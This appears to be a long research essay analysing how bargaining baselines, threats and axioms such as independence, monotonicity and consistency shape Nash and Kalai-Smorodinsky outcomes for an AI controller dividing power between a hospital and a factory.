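Much smaller changes to the baseline can also change the outcome. The rule chooses Q with certainty only if the factory's gain from Q is between 0.4 and 0.75 times the hospital's. P gets some probability if the factory's baseline is more than 0.5 units lower than we assumed, and R gets some if it is more than 1.6 units higher.

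The same thing can happen when the parties are moral outlooks. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) argues for giving everyone's values a say in what advanced AI does. A reader who had tried Nash bargaining between worldviews replied that the results were very sensitive to the default. In the reader's example, one worldview gives weight to suffering everywhere and the other mostly to its own surroundings. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. Nash bargaining picks B, because its gains multiply to 24 and A's to 20. If the default is instead the worst possible outcome, each option's gain rises by 10,000 for the first worldview and by only 2 for the second. The products are then about 120,000 for A and 80,000 for B, so A is chosen even though the first worldview, which rates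 the worst outcome as far worse than the second does, prefers B.

Suppose the hospital would lose L₁ units in a catastrophe and the factory L₂, and a policy would give them h and f on top of avoiding the catastrophe. With the catastrophe as the baseline, the Nash product is (L₁ + h)(L₂ + f). If the losses are far larger than h and f, this ranks policies almost exactly as h/L₁ + f/L₂ does. A catastrophic baseline therefore makes the Nash rule close to a weighted sum in which the parties that would lose most get the smallest weights. If both would lose 1,000 units, the rule chooses P, as the plain utilitarian sum does.

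### Candidates for an AI deployment

The status quo is the easiest baseline to measure, because the hospital and the factory have records of the service they get now. Using it assumes that the present arrangement would continue and that nobody is entitled to something better. It favours whoever the arrangement already serves well. Like the factory with the lowered baseline, a district that has always had the worst supply would tend to end up with less, whether or not that is fair.

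A baseline that forecasts the world without the system allows for change. If an old power line is due to fail next year, the forecast includes the failure, and the AI gets credit for preventing it. But the forecast also needs at least a rough model of how managers, regulators and customers would respond if the talks failed. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that covers everything people might do.

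The parties can also change the forecast. Suppose the factory buys a generator that raises its baseline by 3 units and costs it 0.5. The Nash rule now chooses a lottery with a 35 percent chance of R and a 65 percent chance of Q. Even if the factory never switches the generator on, it gets 4.7, or 4.2 after paying for the generator, compared with 4 before. The hospital's outcome falls from 6 to 4.25.

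A third candidate appears in an example safety specification in davidad's 2024 programme thesis. The specification requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm if the controller had done nothing. The model runs the same storms and equipment failures in both cases and compares what happens to each person. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps this "do-nothing counterfactual" as an example of what specifications should be able to express.

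The test strictly limits the new harm a controller may cause, but does not require it to prevent harm that would happen anyway. Suppose the hospital loses power in one year out of 100 if the controller does nothing. A controller that prevents all those failures but causes a new one every 5,000 years would fail the test, even though it makes power cuts 50 times rarer. A controller that prevents none of the old failures and adds no new ones would pass.

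The thesis uses the do-nothing counterfactual to limit harm, but a designer could also use each party's utility in that case as the bargaining baseline. The designer would then have to decide whether "nothing" means that human operators carry on as before or that nobody balances the grid at all. Once the operators have left and everyone depends on the controller, the second meaning may be the realistic one. If the hospital would lose 12 units on an uncontrolled grid and the factory would lose 2, the rule selects a lottery with a 30 percent chance of R and otherwise Q. The hospital's outcome falls to 4.5 because the hospital depends more on the system than the factory does.

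If AI developers fail to reach an agreement, the natural fallback is a race. Esteban and Sakovics describe the threat point in standard bargaining theory as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction that follows disagreement, and an AI race fits that description. But the developers may disagree about how bad a race would be. In davidad's simplified model of their choice, whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends heavily on how long the safe path takes and how much profit it yields along the way. He hoped it would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

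A company can get a larger share under the Nash rule by being optimistic about a race. Suppose two companies can share 100 units if they cooperate. If they race, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning everything and the other company has a 40 percent chance. Their baselines are therefore 30 and 20, and the Nash rule splits the remaining 50 equally, so they get 55 and 45. If the leader insists that the risk of catastrophe is only 10 percent, it can claim a baseline of 54 while the other company's stays at 20, and the division becomes 67 and 33. The company that is less worried about catastrophe gets more, whether it is right, mistaken or bluffing. The public would start with a very low baseline, because it could suffer in the catastrophe but has no chance of winning the race.

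Using a floor of rights as the baseline would avoid starting from what the parties can do to each other. The philosopher David Gauthier made a related choice when he rejected both the state of nature and mutual threats as the starting point for a social contract. A floor helps parties who are already badly off, but someone has to decide what each party is owed, and there may be no policy that gives everyone what they are owed.

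The effect of a guaranteed minimum also depends on whether the designer puts it in the safety specification or in the baseline. Suppose the hospital has a right to 5 units. If the designer makes this a limit in the specification, the choice stays at Q, which already gives the hospital 6. If the designer makes it the hospital's baseline, the choice moves to a lottery between P, with a 54 percent chance, and Q. This gives the hospital about 8.2 and the factory 2.4, because the hospital gets its 5 units plus a share of whatever the parties gain beyond that. A designer who wants only to guarantee a minimum should therefore put it in the specification.

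### Threats that nobody expects to carry out

In Nash's original theory, the baseline is fixed before the parties start to bargain. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends the theory to cases in which threats can play a role. In a Nobel seminar on Nash's work, Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) discussed the two versions as theories of fixed and variable threats.

With variable threats, each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together set the baseline, and the parties then agree on the Nash solution relative to it. Since both expect to agree, each judges a threat only by how it would change the agreement and ignores the harm that carrying it out would do.

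Narahari gives a simple formula for two parties who can pay each other and whose utility rises in step with money. If the most they can earn together is v, and their baselines are d₁ and d₂, the first party gets

(v + d₁ − d₂) / 2.

The first party's share therefore rises by half a unit for every unit of damage it threatens to do to the second. A threat helps the party making it if carrying it out would hurt the other party more. Narahari calls the resulting hostility the "chilling effect".

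His example, taken from the economist Roger Myerson, has two players with two actions each. The table shows their payoffs if they don't cooperate, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second player chooses C | Second player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 10, 0 | −5, 1 |
| First player chooses B | 0, −5 | 0, 10 |

Together they can earn at most 10, which they can divide as they like. The division depends on how one sets the baseline:

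- If each player simply does what is best for itself when talks fail, they choose B and D. The baseline is (0, 10), and the second player gets everything.
- If each player's baseline is the most it can secure against an opponent who is trying to hurt it, the baseline is (0, 1). The players get 4.5 and 5.5.
- If they choose threats as in Nash's model, the first player threatens A. That would cost it 5 units, but it would hold the second player to 1. The baseline is (−5, 1), and they get 2 and 8.

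According to Narahari, the right method depends on what the players can commit to. Self-interested play suits players who can't commit to anything before the talks fail. Nash's threats suit players who can each commit to a single plan, no matter who ends the talks. The (0, 1) baseline suits players who can each commit to two plans, one to protect themselves if they reject the last offer and one to punish the other player for rejecting it.

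In the grid example, suppose the hospital could have the factory disconnected if the talks failed, which would cost the factory 10 units. The rule would then choose P instead of Q, and the hospital would gain 4 units without carrying out the threat. The hospital would gain something from the threat even if carrying it out would cost the hospital 12 units, more than any of the policies could give it. To bring the choice back to Q, the factory would have to threaten the hospital with a loss of about 12.7 units.

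The factory might not believe such an expensive threat. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce give Nash's solution what they consider a more solid foundation and extend the reasoning to relationships that continue indefinitely, where they argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem. The hospital and the factory have that kind of relationship, since they share the grid every day and either could make life harder for the other while waiting for better terms. Software that carried out a fallback automatically could also make a threat more believable.

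### Attempts to make threats pay less

Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that rules like this encourage people to invent nastier ways of hurting each other. Diffractor is criticizing the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, which gives the same division as Nash's threats when two parties can pay each other. If one party acquires a weapon it has no interest in using, and the other would pay $1,000 to prevent its use, the owner can demand $500 to leave it unused.

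Diffractor faults one of the axioms from which the CoCo value follows, that having more options can never leave a party worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. Getting a wheel can leave that driver worse off, because the opponent can then demand that the driver sometimes swerve too. Similarly, one might make concessions to someone who can't help causing harm, but refuse them to someone who chooses to cause it.

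Diffractor instead proposes a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. This is a plan, possibly coordinated by a shared random signal, in which no party could do better by deviating while the others follow it. The parties then divide equally whatever they gain by cooperating. A party can't use a threat that it would regret carrying out, because carrying it out would not be its best response.

Banning threats doesn't always help the weaker side. In Narahari's example, the only correlated equilibrium is for the players to choose B and D, which gives the first player nothing. Under Nash's threats, that player gets 2, solely because it can threaten the other. A ban protects people from extortion, but it also protects the advantage of whoever does best without an agreement.

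Diffractor presents the idea as unfinished. Many games have a range of correlated equilibria, and it is unclear which would be fair. With more than two parties, the value that a group can secure depends on whether the outsiders fight one another or unite against it. One reader objected that a party could reasonably adopt a policy of carrying out its threats, so the threats needn't be empty. The reader also noted that parties might try to change their own preferences before the talks to get a better fallback.

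Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, ranks the parties in random order. Those near the top pay the others only the minimum needed to win their cooperation, and the rule averages the results over all possible orders. Giving the parties buttons that destroy one another's utility, and that are free to press, doesn't change the outcome. A party can still extract payment by threatening to do something that would benefit it, but it gets less than under the CoCo value. If an action would earn one person $10 and cost another $100, the second pays $10 to prevent it instead of $55.

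One reader applied this rule to a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. Because throwing it away gains the baker nothing, the customer owes him about a cent. He can recover the cost of the ingredients only by agreeing on a price before baking. A company that has already paid for equipment on a shared grid could face the same problem, so a designer using such a rule should hold the negotiation before the parties invest.

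Davidad's random-dictator baseline also protects against some threats. If the factory's fallback falls by 10, the hospital as dictator would still choose P and the factory would still choose R, so the baseline stays at (5.5, 3.5). But a threat can give the dictator more Pareto improvements to choose from. Suppose another policy gives the hospital 12 and the factory −5. Once the factory's fallback is −10, that policy becomes permissible and the hospital would choose it. The baseline then changes to (6.5, 0.5), and the final choice becomes a lottery with about a 65 percent chance of P and a 35 percent chance of Q. The factory's outcome falls to about 2.1.

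### Boundaries as a place to walk away to

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, looks for a fallback that the parties can't change while they negotiate. Utility theory doesn't provide one because its zero point is arbitrary. Negotiators often use the best alternative to an agreement, but that alternative can depend on what happens during the talks. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, the other person may go to the police instead of going home, which changes what the person who made the threat gets if the talks fail.

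A fixed fallback therefore needs protection. Critch suggests basing the fallback on the boundaries that separate living systems from their surroundings, such as a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a network's firewall or a national border. Norms like "mind your own business" protect these boundaries and give each person something to fall back on if bargaining fails. He would first ask whether a strong physical boundary already exists, then whether a social convention protects the boundary. If the answer to both is no, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing which positions they would occupy. He offers this as a research idea, and it doesn't yet include a formula for the baseline.

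The idea works well against threats to break into someone's home or computer. It is harder to apply to a shared grid, because both parties depend on the same wires. If walking away means running on one's own equipment, a hospital with backup generators might lose 2 units and a factory without any might lose 12. The Nash rule would then choose P, which benefits the more self-sufficient party. If each party's existing connection counts as part of its own territory, the baseline is close to the status quo and the rule chooses Q. The parties would therefore have to agree on who owns what before a boundary could settle their dispute.

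One of Critch's readers suggested that there may be a series of fallbacks, in which the conflict escalates each time a bargain fails and the parties bargain again within tighter and less comfortable boundaries. If so, a designer would also have to decide how much escalation the baseline should include.

### Writing the baseline into the world model

A formal world model makes the baseline easier to inspect. In the do-nothing specification, the modellers run the same model with and without the controller, so anyone with access can see what they assumed about the case without it. Davidad's thesis requires teams of people to audit the models and review every change. If someone lowered the factory's fallback by 10 units, the factory could find the change in the record and challenge it.

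Ammann expects such checks to become more important as verification scales up, because trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases where a specification gives the wrong result.

A verifier could also show when a disagreement about the baseline doesn't matter. With the hospital's baseline at zero, the Nash rule chooses Q for every factory baseline from −0.5 to 1.6. If the parties' forecasts all fall in that range, they can disagree and still accept the same policy. But if the hospital's forecast for the factory is −10 and the factory's own is 0, they have to settle on a forecast, because the choice between P and Q depends on it.

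Evidence can settle only part of such a dispute. Once the controller is running, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Ammann's programme would compare incoming data with the world model, but all of that data will come from a world with the controller in it. A reader of Diffractor's post noticed that bargaining in general has the same difficulty, because if the parties always agree, nobody learns how the conflict would have gone. Records from before deployment would help for a while, and so would leaving one district under the old arrangement, but both would become less informative as the rest of the grid changes.

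Data cannot determine whether the baseline should be the status quo, a forecast or a floor of rights. In a comment about his own design, Davidad wrote that the AI's argument that its plan meets the specification contains "nothing normative", and that people should have the normative arguments before or while they draft the specification. Using a formal model therefore moves the dispute about the baseline to the drafting stage. That is an improvement if every party can take part, because they can argue over a written assumption before anyone acts on it. If one party controls the drafting, it can use the model to increase its bargaining power without making an open threat.

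The drafters could at least ask the verifier to apply Diffractor's test, which checks that each party's fallback action is the best one for that party if the talks fail. A threat by the hospital to disconnect the factory would fail the test if carrying it out would leave the hospital 12 units worse off. The threat could pass if disconnecting the factory would free up power for the hospital, so the drafters would still have to decide whether the hospital has any right to disconnect it.

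## Should options nobody chose affect the agreement?

Under the Nash rule, a party gets more by improving its fallback but may gain nothing by improving its best possible outcome. Suppose engineers find an error in the safety proof for P, so that only Q and R remain. The hospital's largest possible gain falls from 10 to 6, and the factory's stays at 6. The Nash rule chooses Q with or without P, but without P, Q gives the hospital its largest possible gain and the factory only two thirds of its own.

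Many bargaining theorists find the independence axiom, on which Nash's proof relies, hard to accept because what a party could have had seems relevant to what it can fairly claim. According to Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Nash himself expressed misgivings about the axiom in 1953, and Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that it applies even when removing options favours particular parties. Thomson prefers the name "contraction independence", which doesn't assume that the missing options were irrelevant. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, objects that a smaller feasible set can change the balance of power between the parties, and the axiom keeps the agreement from reflecting that change.

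### A rule that counts each party's best case

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, does change when P is removed. With all three policies available, it selects a lottery with a 7 percent chance of P and otherwise Q. Each party gets about 63 percent of its largest possible gain, which is 6.30 for the hospital and 3.78 for the factory. Without P, it selects a lottery with a 29 percent chance of R and otherwise Q. The fraction rises to about 76 percent, and both parties gain 4.57. Removing P therefore lowers the hospital's gain by 1.7 units, even though P had only a 7 percent chance of being used to run the grid.

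Strictly speaking, this doesn't violate independence, because the first lottery included P and the solution had to change when P was removed. Removing R instead is a cleaner test, because the lottery between P and Q remains available. The factory's largest possible gain falls from 6 to 4, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (7.39, 2.96). The Nash solution again stays at Q.

Raiffa proposed this solution in 1953 as a method for arbitrators. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (Roth, 1979) reports that Crott proposed it again in 1971 on the basis of experimental results. The laboratory evidence is mixed, since the agreements Navarro and Veszteg observed did fit independence.

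Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave axioms for the solution. They also gave an example in which the Nash rule seems to respond in the wrong direction. *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), a summary of their paper, reproduces the example with its numbers. The baseline is (0, 0). The first feasible set is spanned by (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75). The second is spanned by (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.7), and it contains the first.

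The change raises the most the second party can get at every positive level of the first party's utility. That maximum rises from 0.83 to 0.85 when the first party gets 0.5, and from 0 to 0.7 when the first party gets 1. Yet the Nash solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), so the second party ends up with less. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.77, 0.77).

A defender of the Nash rule can explain the drop. In the larger set, the second party could keep 0.75 if the first took 0.83. Moving from there to (1, 0.7) raises the first party's gain by 20 percent and lowers the second's by about 7 percent, and a trade of this kind always counts as an improvement under the rule. This explanation gives the second party little comfort, because its opportunities have improved and it still has to give something up so that the first party can gain.

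### The monotonicity axiom

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with an axiom that rules this out. Let b₁(S) be the most the first party can get in a feasible set S, and let g_S(x) be the most the second party can get if the first gets at least x. Suppose two feasible sets S and T have the same baseline and b₁(S) = b₁(T). If g_S(x) ≤ g_T(x) for every x, the second party must get at least as much in T as in S. The same must hold with the parties' roles swapped.

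Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that, for two parties, their solution is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. The proof is as short as Nash's. Scale invariance lets us divide the hospital's gains on the grid by 10 and the factory's by 6, so that each party's maximum is 1 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point is (0.63, 0.63). A smaller set, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.63, 0.63), stays the same when the parties are swapped, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (0.63, 0.63) from it. The real grid offers each party at least as much at every level of the other's gain, and each party's maximum is the same in both sets. By monotonicity, each party must therefore get at least 0.63 on the real grid, and (0.63, 0.63) is the only feasible point that gives both of them that much.

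Nash's proof surrounds the feasible set with a larger triangle, which includes some outcomes that no certified policy or lottery can deliver. The proof here uses a smaller set inside the feasible set, so the parties could reach every outcome in it, though some may require throwing away utility. People who distrust arguments that rely on unavailable options may therefore prefer it.

Nakamura proposes a middle ground, weakening independence so that it applies only when, in suitable units, the parties' largest possible gains are equal to each other both before and after the removal. The rule could then change its choice if P were removed, but not if the removed policy left both maxima unchanged. With the other standard axioms, this gives a family of rules that compare weighted products of the parties' gains, each divided by that party's maximum. The weights depend on the outcome being evaluated.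 The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are the two extremes of the family.

How much the objection matters depends on why a designer wants the Nash product. Nakamura concedes that it loses its force if someone supplies a welfare function (a fixed ranking of outcomes) from outside, because the best outcome in a large set is then still the best in any smaller set that contains it. A designer who adopts Garrabrant's geometric mean as a standard of what is good for the group has such a ranking, and has no reason to reconsider Q because P failed. Nakamura thinks scale invariance then becomes the doubtful axiom, since a fixed ranking need not adjust to each new dispute.

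The answer is different for a designer who instead defends the rule as a forecast of hard bargaining. In the alternating-offers model, a party that refuses an offer gets either a counter-offer or the baseline, never its favourite policy, so the proposals approach Q whether or not P is on the list. A party's best case therefore gives it no bargaining power in that model, although it might in others.

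### Three or more parties

The rival theorem covers only two parties. Roth proved that with three or more parties, no rule can satisfy all of Pareto optimality, symmetry and even a weak form of monotonicity. The weak form requires that if one feasible set contains another, and every party's largest possible gain is the same in both, nobody gets less in the larger set.

Roth's proof works for three or more parties, but the smallest case is enough to show the idea. Suppose the hospital, the factory and the neighbourhood can choose between two policies. The first gives them gains of (0, 1, 1), in that order, and the second gives (1, 0, 1). Every Pareto-optimal choice is one of these policies or a lottery between them, so the neighbourhood always gets 1.

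If the set is enlarged to include every combination of gains from 0 to 1 that adds up to no more than 2, each party's maximum is still 1. The parties are in identical positions, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require gains of two thirds each. The neighbourhood's gain falls from 1 to two thirds although options were only added, which violates monotonicity.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution keeps monotonicity but gives up Pareto optimality. In the smaller set, all three parties have a maximum gain of 1, so the rule requires their gains to be equal. They are equal only at the baseline, so the rule recommends no deal. If the parties can throw utility away, it recommends a gain of a half for each, which wastes half of the neighbourhood's gain without helping anyone. The Nash rule chooses an even lottery, which gives the neighbourhood a gain of 1 and the other two parties a half each.

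The clash disappears if it is always possible to take a little from one party and give something to all the others. That seems unlikely on a shared grid with many parties. For example, a neighbourhood that cares only about noise may have nothing the hospital could use.

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, restores efficiency with a lexicographic maxmin rule. In its usual form, such a rule compares the fraction of its best-case gain that each party receives. It makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In Roth's smaller set, it gives the neighbourhood its full gain and so agrees with the Nash rule. However, Imai's theorem restricts monotonicity to comparable sets and brings back a limited form of independence, which applies when removing options leaves everyone's best case unchanged. Treutlein considers the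 axioms for more than two parties contrived compared with those for the Nash solution.

Treutlein also objects to how the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats parties that want the same thing. Counting the hospital's doctors and patients separately doesn't change the solution, since both have the same gains and the same maximum, but Treutlein thinks two people should count for more than one. On a grid, this could equally be an advantage, because an institution that can register as several parties has a reason to do so under the Nash rule but not under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

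### Consistency instead of independence

The Nash product can also be derived without the independence axiom. Lensberg (1985) used another axiom instead in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, and the result appeared in a journal as *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988).

Lensberg illustrates the axiom, usually called consistency, with a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who ask an arbitrator how to share the payment for a house. The bricklayer works first, collects the agreed share and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start without a larger part of what remains. If the arbitrator now supports the carpenter, the painter will be surprised, because nothing in the contract has changed. The axiom forbids such reversals. If we hold some parties at the gains the rule gave them and apply the rule again to the others, the others must get the same as before.

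The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can fail this test. Suppose the house earns the three a total of $100,000, and each values money in proportion to the amount, except that the painter has no use for more than $50,000. The solution gives the bricklayer and the carpenter $40,000 each and the painter $20,000. If the bricklayer takes the $40,000 and leaves, $60,000 remains. The carpenter could then get at most $60,000 and the painter still $50,000, so applying the solution again gives the carpenter about $32,700 and the painter $27,300. The Nash solution gives each of the three a third, and the two who stay would still divide the remainder equally.

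Lensberg proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies consistency, Pareto optimality, scale invariance and anonymity, a slightly stronger version of symmetry. The main step of the proof turns a dispute between two parties into a symmetric one among many:

1. Choose units that put the Nash point of the original dispute at (1, 1).
2. Add more parties and imagine everyone in a ring. Each neighbouring pair in turn faces a copy of the original dispute while everyone else gets 1. Allow lotteries between these arrangements.
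3. Everyone's position is now the same, so anonymity requires equal gains. With n parties, no outcome has gains that add up to more than n, so Pareto optimality gives each party 1.
4. Hold everyone except the first pair at 1. If the ring is large enough, the pair faces the original dispute again, and by consistency they must choose (1, 1).

This works directly when the edge of the feasible set is straight near the Nash point. A further construction covers corners such as Q.

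The theorem needs an unlimited number of potential parties. If there were only two, consistency would impose almost no constraint, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would satisfy all four axioms. Lensberg also constructs other rules that satisfy the axioms when the number is larger but finite. With at least three potential parties, these rules no longer qualify if small changes in the dispute must also have small effects on the outcome. With this added requirement, consistency has to hold only for pairs.

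Someone who rejects independence could reject consistency for much the same reason. When the bricklayer leaves, the carpenter's best case falls from $100,000 to $60,000 and the painter's doesn't change, which is the sort of biased removal that troubled Luce and Raiffa. But consistency has a practical argument that independence lacks, because people who sign an agreement want it to still hold after someone has received their share and left.

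Lensberg was also thinking of public services such as municipal electricity companies, universities and airlines, each of which tries to divide costs and benefits fairly among its own clients. An allocation that is fair for society as a whole can last only if each service also regards it as fair. Together with Pareto optimality and continuity, this condition requires a rule that maximises a sum of separate terms, one for each person, so that each service can work with the terms for its own clients. Adding scale invariance makes each term a weighted logarithm, so the rule maximises a weighted Nash product. Several AI controllers that serve overlapping groups would face the same requirement.

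Lensberg's results also show that replacing scale invariance with monotonicity, while keeping Pareto optimality, anonymity and consistency, leaves only one rule, leximin. It helps the worst-off party first, then the next worst-off, and so on. Because leximin compares the parties' utility levels directly, a designer who wants both consistency and monotonicity has to decide how well off the hospital is compared with the factory.

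### When the list of policies is incomplete

The designers of an AI controller will never see all the policies it could follow. A search produces some candidates, a verifier rejects some of those, and the list may change again before deployment. Kıbrıs's description of independence fits this situation. The parties agree on an outcome, later learn that fewer options are feasible than they thought, and keep the agreed outcome if it is still available.

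This suggests a reply to the objection. If the parties settle on Q and the proof for P later turns out to be faulty, they don't have to renegotiate. The planner can discard rejected candidates without affecting anyone's claim. Davidad gave other reasons for choosing the Nash product, so this argument is a reconstruction.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would also give the parties a private interest in the safety specification. The hospital would gain more than a unit if a tighter bound excluded R, and the factory would gain 0.8 if a different bound excluded P. Each could present its demand as concern for safety. Under the Nash rule, neither exclusion changes the agreement, so neither party has that reason to lobby for it.

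But independence protects the result only if the chosen policy was on the list. If the search never found Q, the Nash rule would select a lottery between P and R, and both parties would be worse off than with Q. The bargaining axioms place no limit on how far a search can fall short, which is a computational question.

Discarding candidates too early can also do harm. Suppose the planner compares P, Q and R, keeps only Q, and then finds a policy W with gains of (1, 9). A lottery with a 20 percent chance of W and otherwise Q gives both parties 5, for a Nash product of 25. If P were still on the list, a lottery between P and W would give gains of about 5.56 and 4.94, for a product of 27.5. Independence allows the planner to remove losing options from a finished list, but those options may not keep losing if the list grows.

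This problem goes away if the parties can't use lotteries, because each policy then has a fixed Nash product and the planner needs to keep only the best one so far. If they can use lotteries, the planner can safely drop any policy that another policy or a mixture of others matches or beats for every party, but it should keep the rest until the search is over.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends more on which policies the search happens to find. Suppose the hospital's engineers add a certified policy that gives the hospital 11 and the factory nothing. This raises the hospital's maximum to 11 and moves the solution from (6.30, 3.78) to about (6.56, 3.58). The solution gives the new policy no probability, so the policy's only effect is to strengthen the hospital's claim. The factory then has a reason to add an extreme policy of its own.

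Whether this is a defect depends on where the options come from. The hospital seems to have a fair claim based on what it would have gained under P if it paid for the batteries that make P possible, but not if P is on the list because one team of engineers searched longer than another. In either case, the hospital could never have imposed P, because the factory would have had to accept a gain of only 1. When an automated search produces the list, whether an option appears will usually depend more on how long the search ran than on what either party contributed, so independence is the safer axiom.

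Even under the Nash rule, a policy that gives the factory nothing changes the choice from Q if it gives the hospital more than 12. If the hospital's engineers found one that gave the hospital 20, the Nash rule would choose a lottery with a 29 percent chance of that policy and a 71 percent chance of Q. On average, the hospital would gain 10 and the factory about 2.9. This respects independence, since the new policy is part of the chosen lottery. The factory could ask for a ban on policies that leave a party with nothing, but the ban would still allow a version that gave the factory 0.1, which would have almost the same effect.

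## Is the Nash outcome fair?

Under the Nash rule, a cautious party gets less than a bold one, even if both have the same baseline and options. Critics consider this unfair, and they raise similar objections to how the rule counts parties and how it treats those who are poor or can't take part.

### Caution lowers a party's share

Suppose two parties can divide 100 units of money, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The bold party's utility equals the amount it receives. The cautious party's utility is the square root of the amount it receives, so it would be equally happy with 25 for certain or a coin toss between 100 and nothing. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two utilities, which gives the cautious party 33.3 and the bold one 66.7. The product is then 66.7 × √33.3, or about 385, compared with about 354 for an equal split.

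Starting from an equal split, one more unit of money raises the bold party's gain by 2 percent, while one less lowers the cautious party's gain by 1 percent. The Nash solution therefore gives the bold party more money, up to the point where the two percentages are equal. Because the cautious party's gain is the square root of the money it receives, its money has an exponent of one half in the Nash product, which is half the weight given to the bold party's money.

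Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, describe this as one of the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler generalized it in 1981: when the possible agreements involve no risk, a party that becomes more risk-averse never gets a better deal, and its opponent never gets a worse one. As a party becomes more risk-averse, its utility levels off faster as its share grows. An extra unit then raises its gain by a smaller percentage than before, so giving it that unit does less to increase the product of the two parties' gains, which the Nash solution maximizes. Switching to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In the example, the cautious party would get 38.2.

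The same thing can happen on the grid. The hospital values Q the same as a lottery with a 60 percent chance of P and a 40 percent chance of the baseline. Suppose it becomes much more afraid of no deal, so that Q is now worth an 88 percent chance of P, and R a 56 percent chance. Its gains from P, Q and R become 10, 8.8 and 5.6. The rule then selects a lottery with a 37.5 percent chance of R and a 62.5 percent chance of Q, and the factory's gain rises from 4 to 4.75.

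Caution can also help a party. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a party worse off than no deal. The more cautious that party is, the better the terms it needs to accept the risk. For example, policy T gives the hospital −2 units and the factory 12. With T available, the rule gave a lottery with a 37 percent chance of T and a 63 percent chance of P. If the hospital minded losses twice as much, T would count as −4 for it, and the chance of T would fall to 31 percent.

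Attitudes to risk affect how the Nash solution divides money, which is odd because the agreed split involves no gamble. According to Volij and Winter, Roth interprets the relevant risk as the chance that the talks fail, but they object that this chance is not part of Nash's model. It is part of the alternating-offers game with breakdowns, where caution does weaken a party's position. But a bargaining solver doesn't break off talks, so a hospital that gets less because it fears a breakdown is losing money over a risk that the design was supposed to remove.

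One could reply that the cautious party is also easier to satisfy. A third of the money gives it 58 percent of the utility it would get from the full amount, while two thirds gives the bold party 67 percent. But this assumes that the square root measures how much the money is worth to the cautious party, when it may only reflect a dislike of gambling. Ordinary utility functions don't separate the two. Volij and Winter use an alternative theory by Menahem Yaari that does, by treating dislike of risk as a distortion of probabilities instead of amounts of money. Under this theory, the Nash rule gives two cautious parties an equal split, however cautious each of them is. Designers who think hospitals shouldn't lose out for being careful would need some way to separate the value of money from dislike of gambling, and questions about lotteries alone don't provide one.

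### A rich bargainer and a poor one

Poverty can have the same effect as caution. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a rich person and a poor one will receive a sum of money if they agree on how to divide it. The poor person needs the money more, and so has more to fear from failing to agree.

Suppose a rich person and a poor person are dividing 100, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their total wealth. The rich person already has 10,000. If the poor person has 10, the Nash rule gives them about 34. If they have only 1, they need the money more, but the rule gives them about 23.

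This is a plausible forecast of what the two would agree on. Amartya Sen objects that a likely bargain need not be just. Workers who would otherwise starve may accept terrible wages, and their agreement doesn't make the wages fair.

Unequal starting points also carry over into the outcome when money is worth the same to both parties. If they start with 100 and 10, and cooperation produces another 20, the Nash rule gives each 10 more, so they end up with 110 and 20. Dividing everything equally would give them 65 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* notes that if the baseline reflects the parties' relative strength without an agreement, there is very little room for redistribution. The philosopher Brian Barry called the resulting theory "justice as mutual advantage", which the entry describes as unsatisfactory by any minimal standard of impartiality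 or equality.

A defender can answer that the rule for a power grid doesn't have to correct every inequality in society, because governments can do that with taxes and benefits. This is reasonable when one hospital bargains with one factory, but less convincing in the case davidad had in mind, where all citizens bargain over how to use an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period. Few outside institutions would be strong enough to correct the results of that bargain.

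### How many parties is a factory?

Suppose the factory registers as two companies with identical preferences. This changes nothing about the grid or anyone's preferences, but the rule now maximises the hospital's gain times the square of the factory's. The result is a lottery with a 13 percent chance of R and an 87 percent chance of Q, so the gains move from (6, 4) to about (5.33, 4.27). With three companies they would be (4, 4.8), and with 15 or more the outcome would be R for certain, leaving the hospital with a gain of 1.

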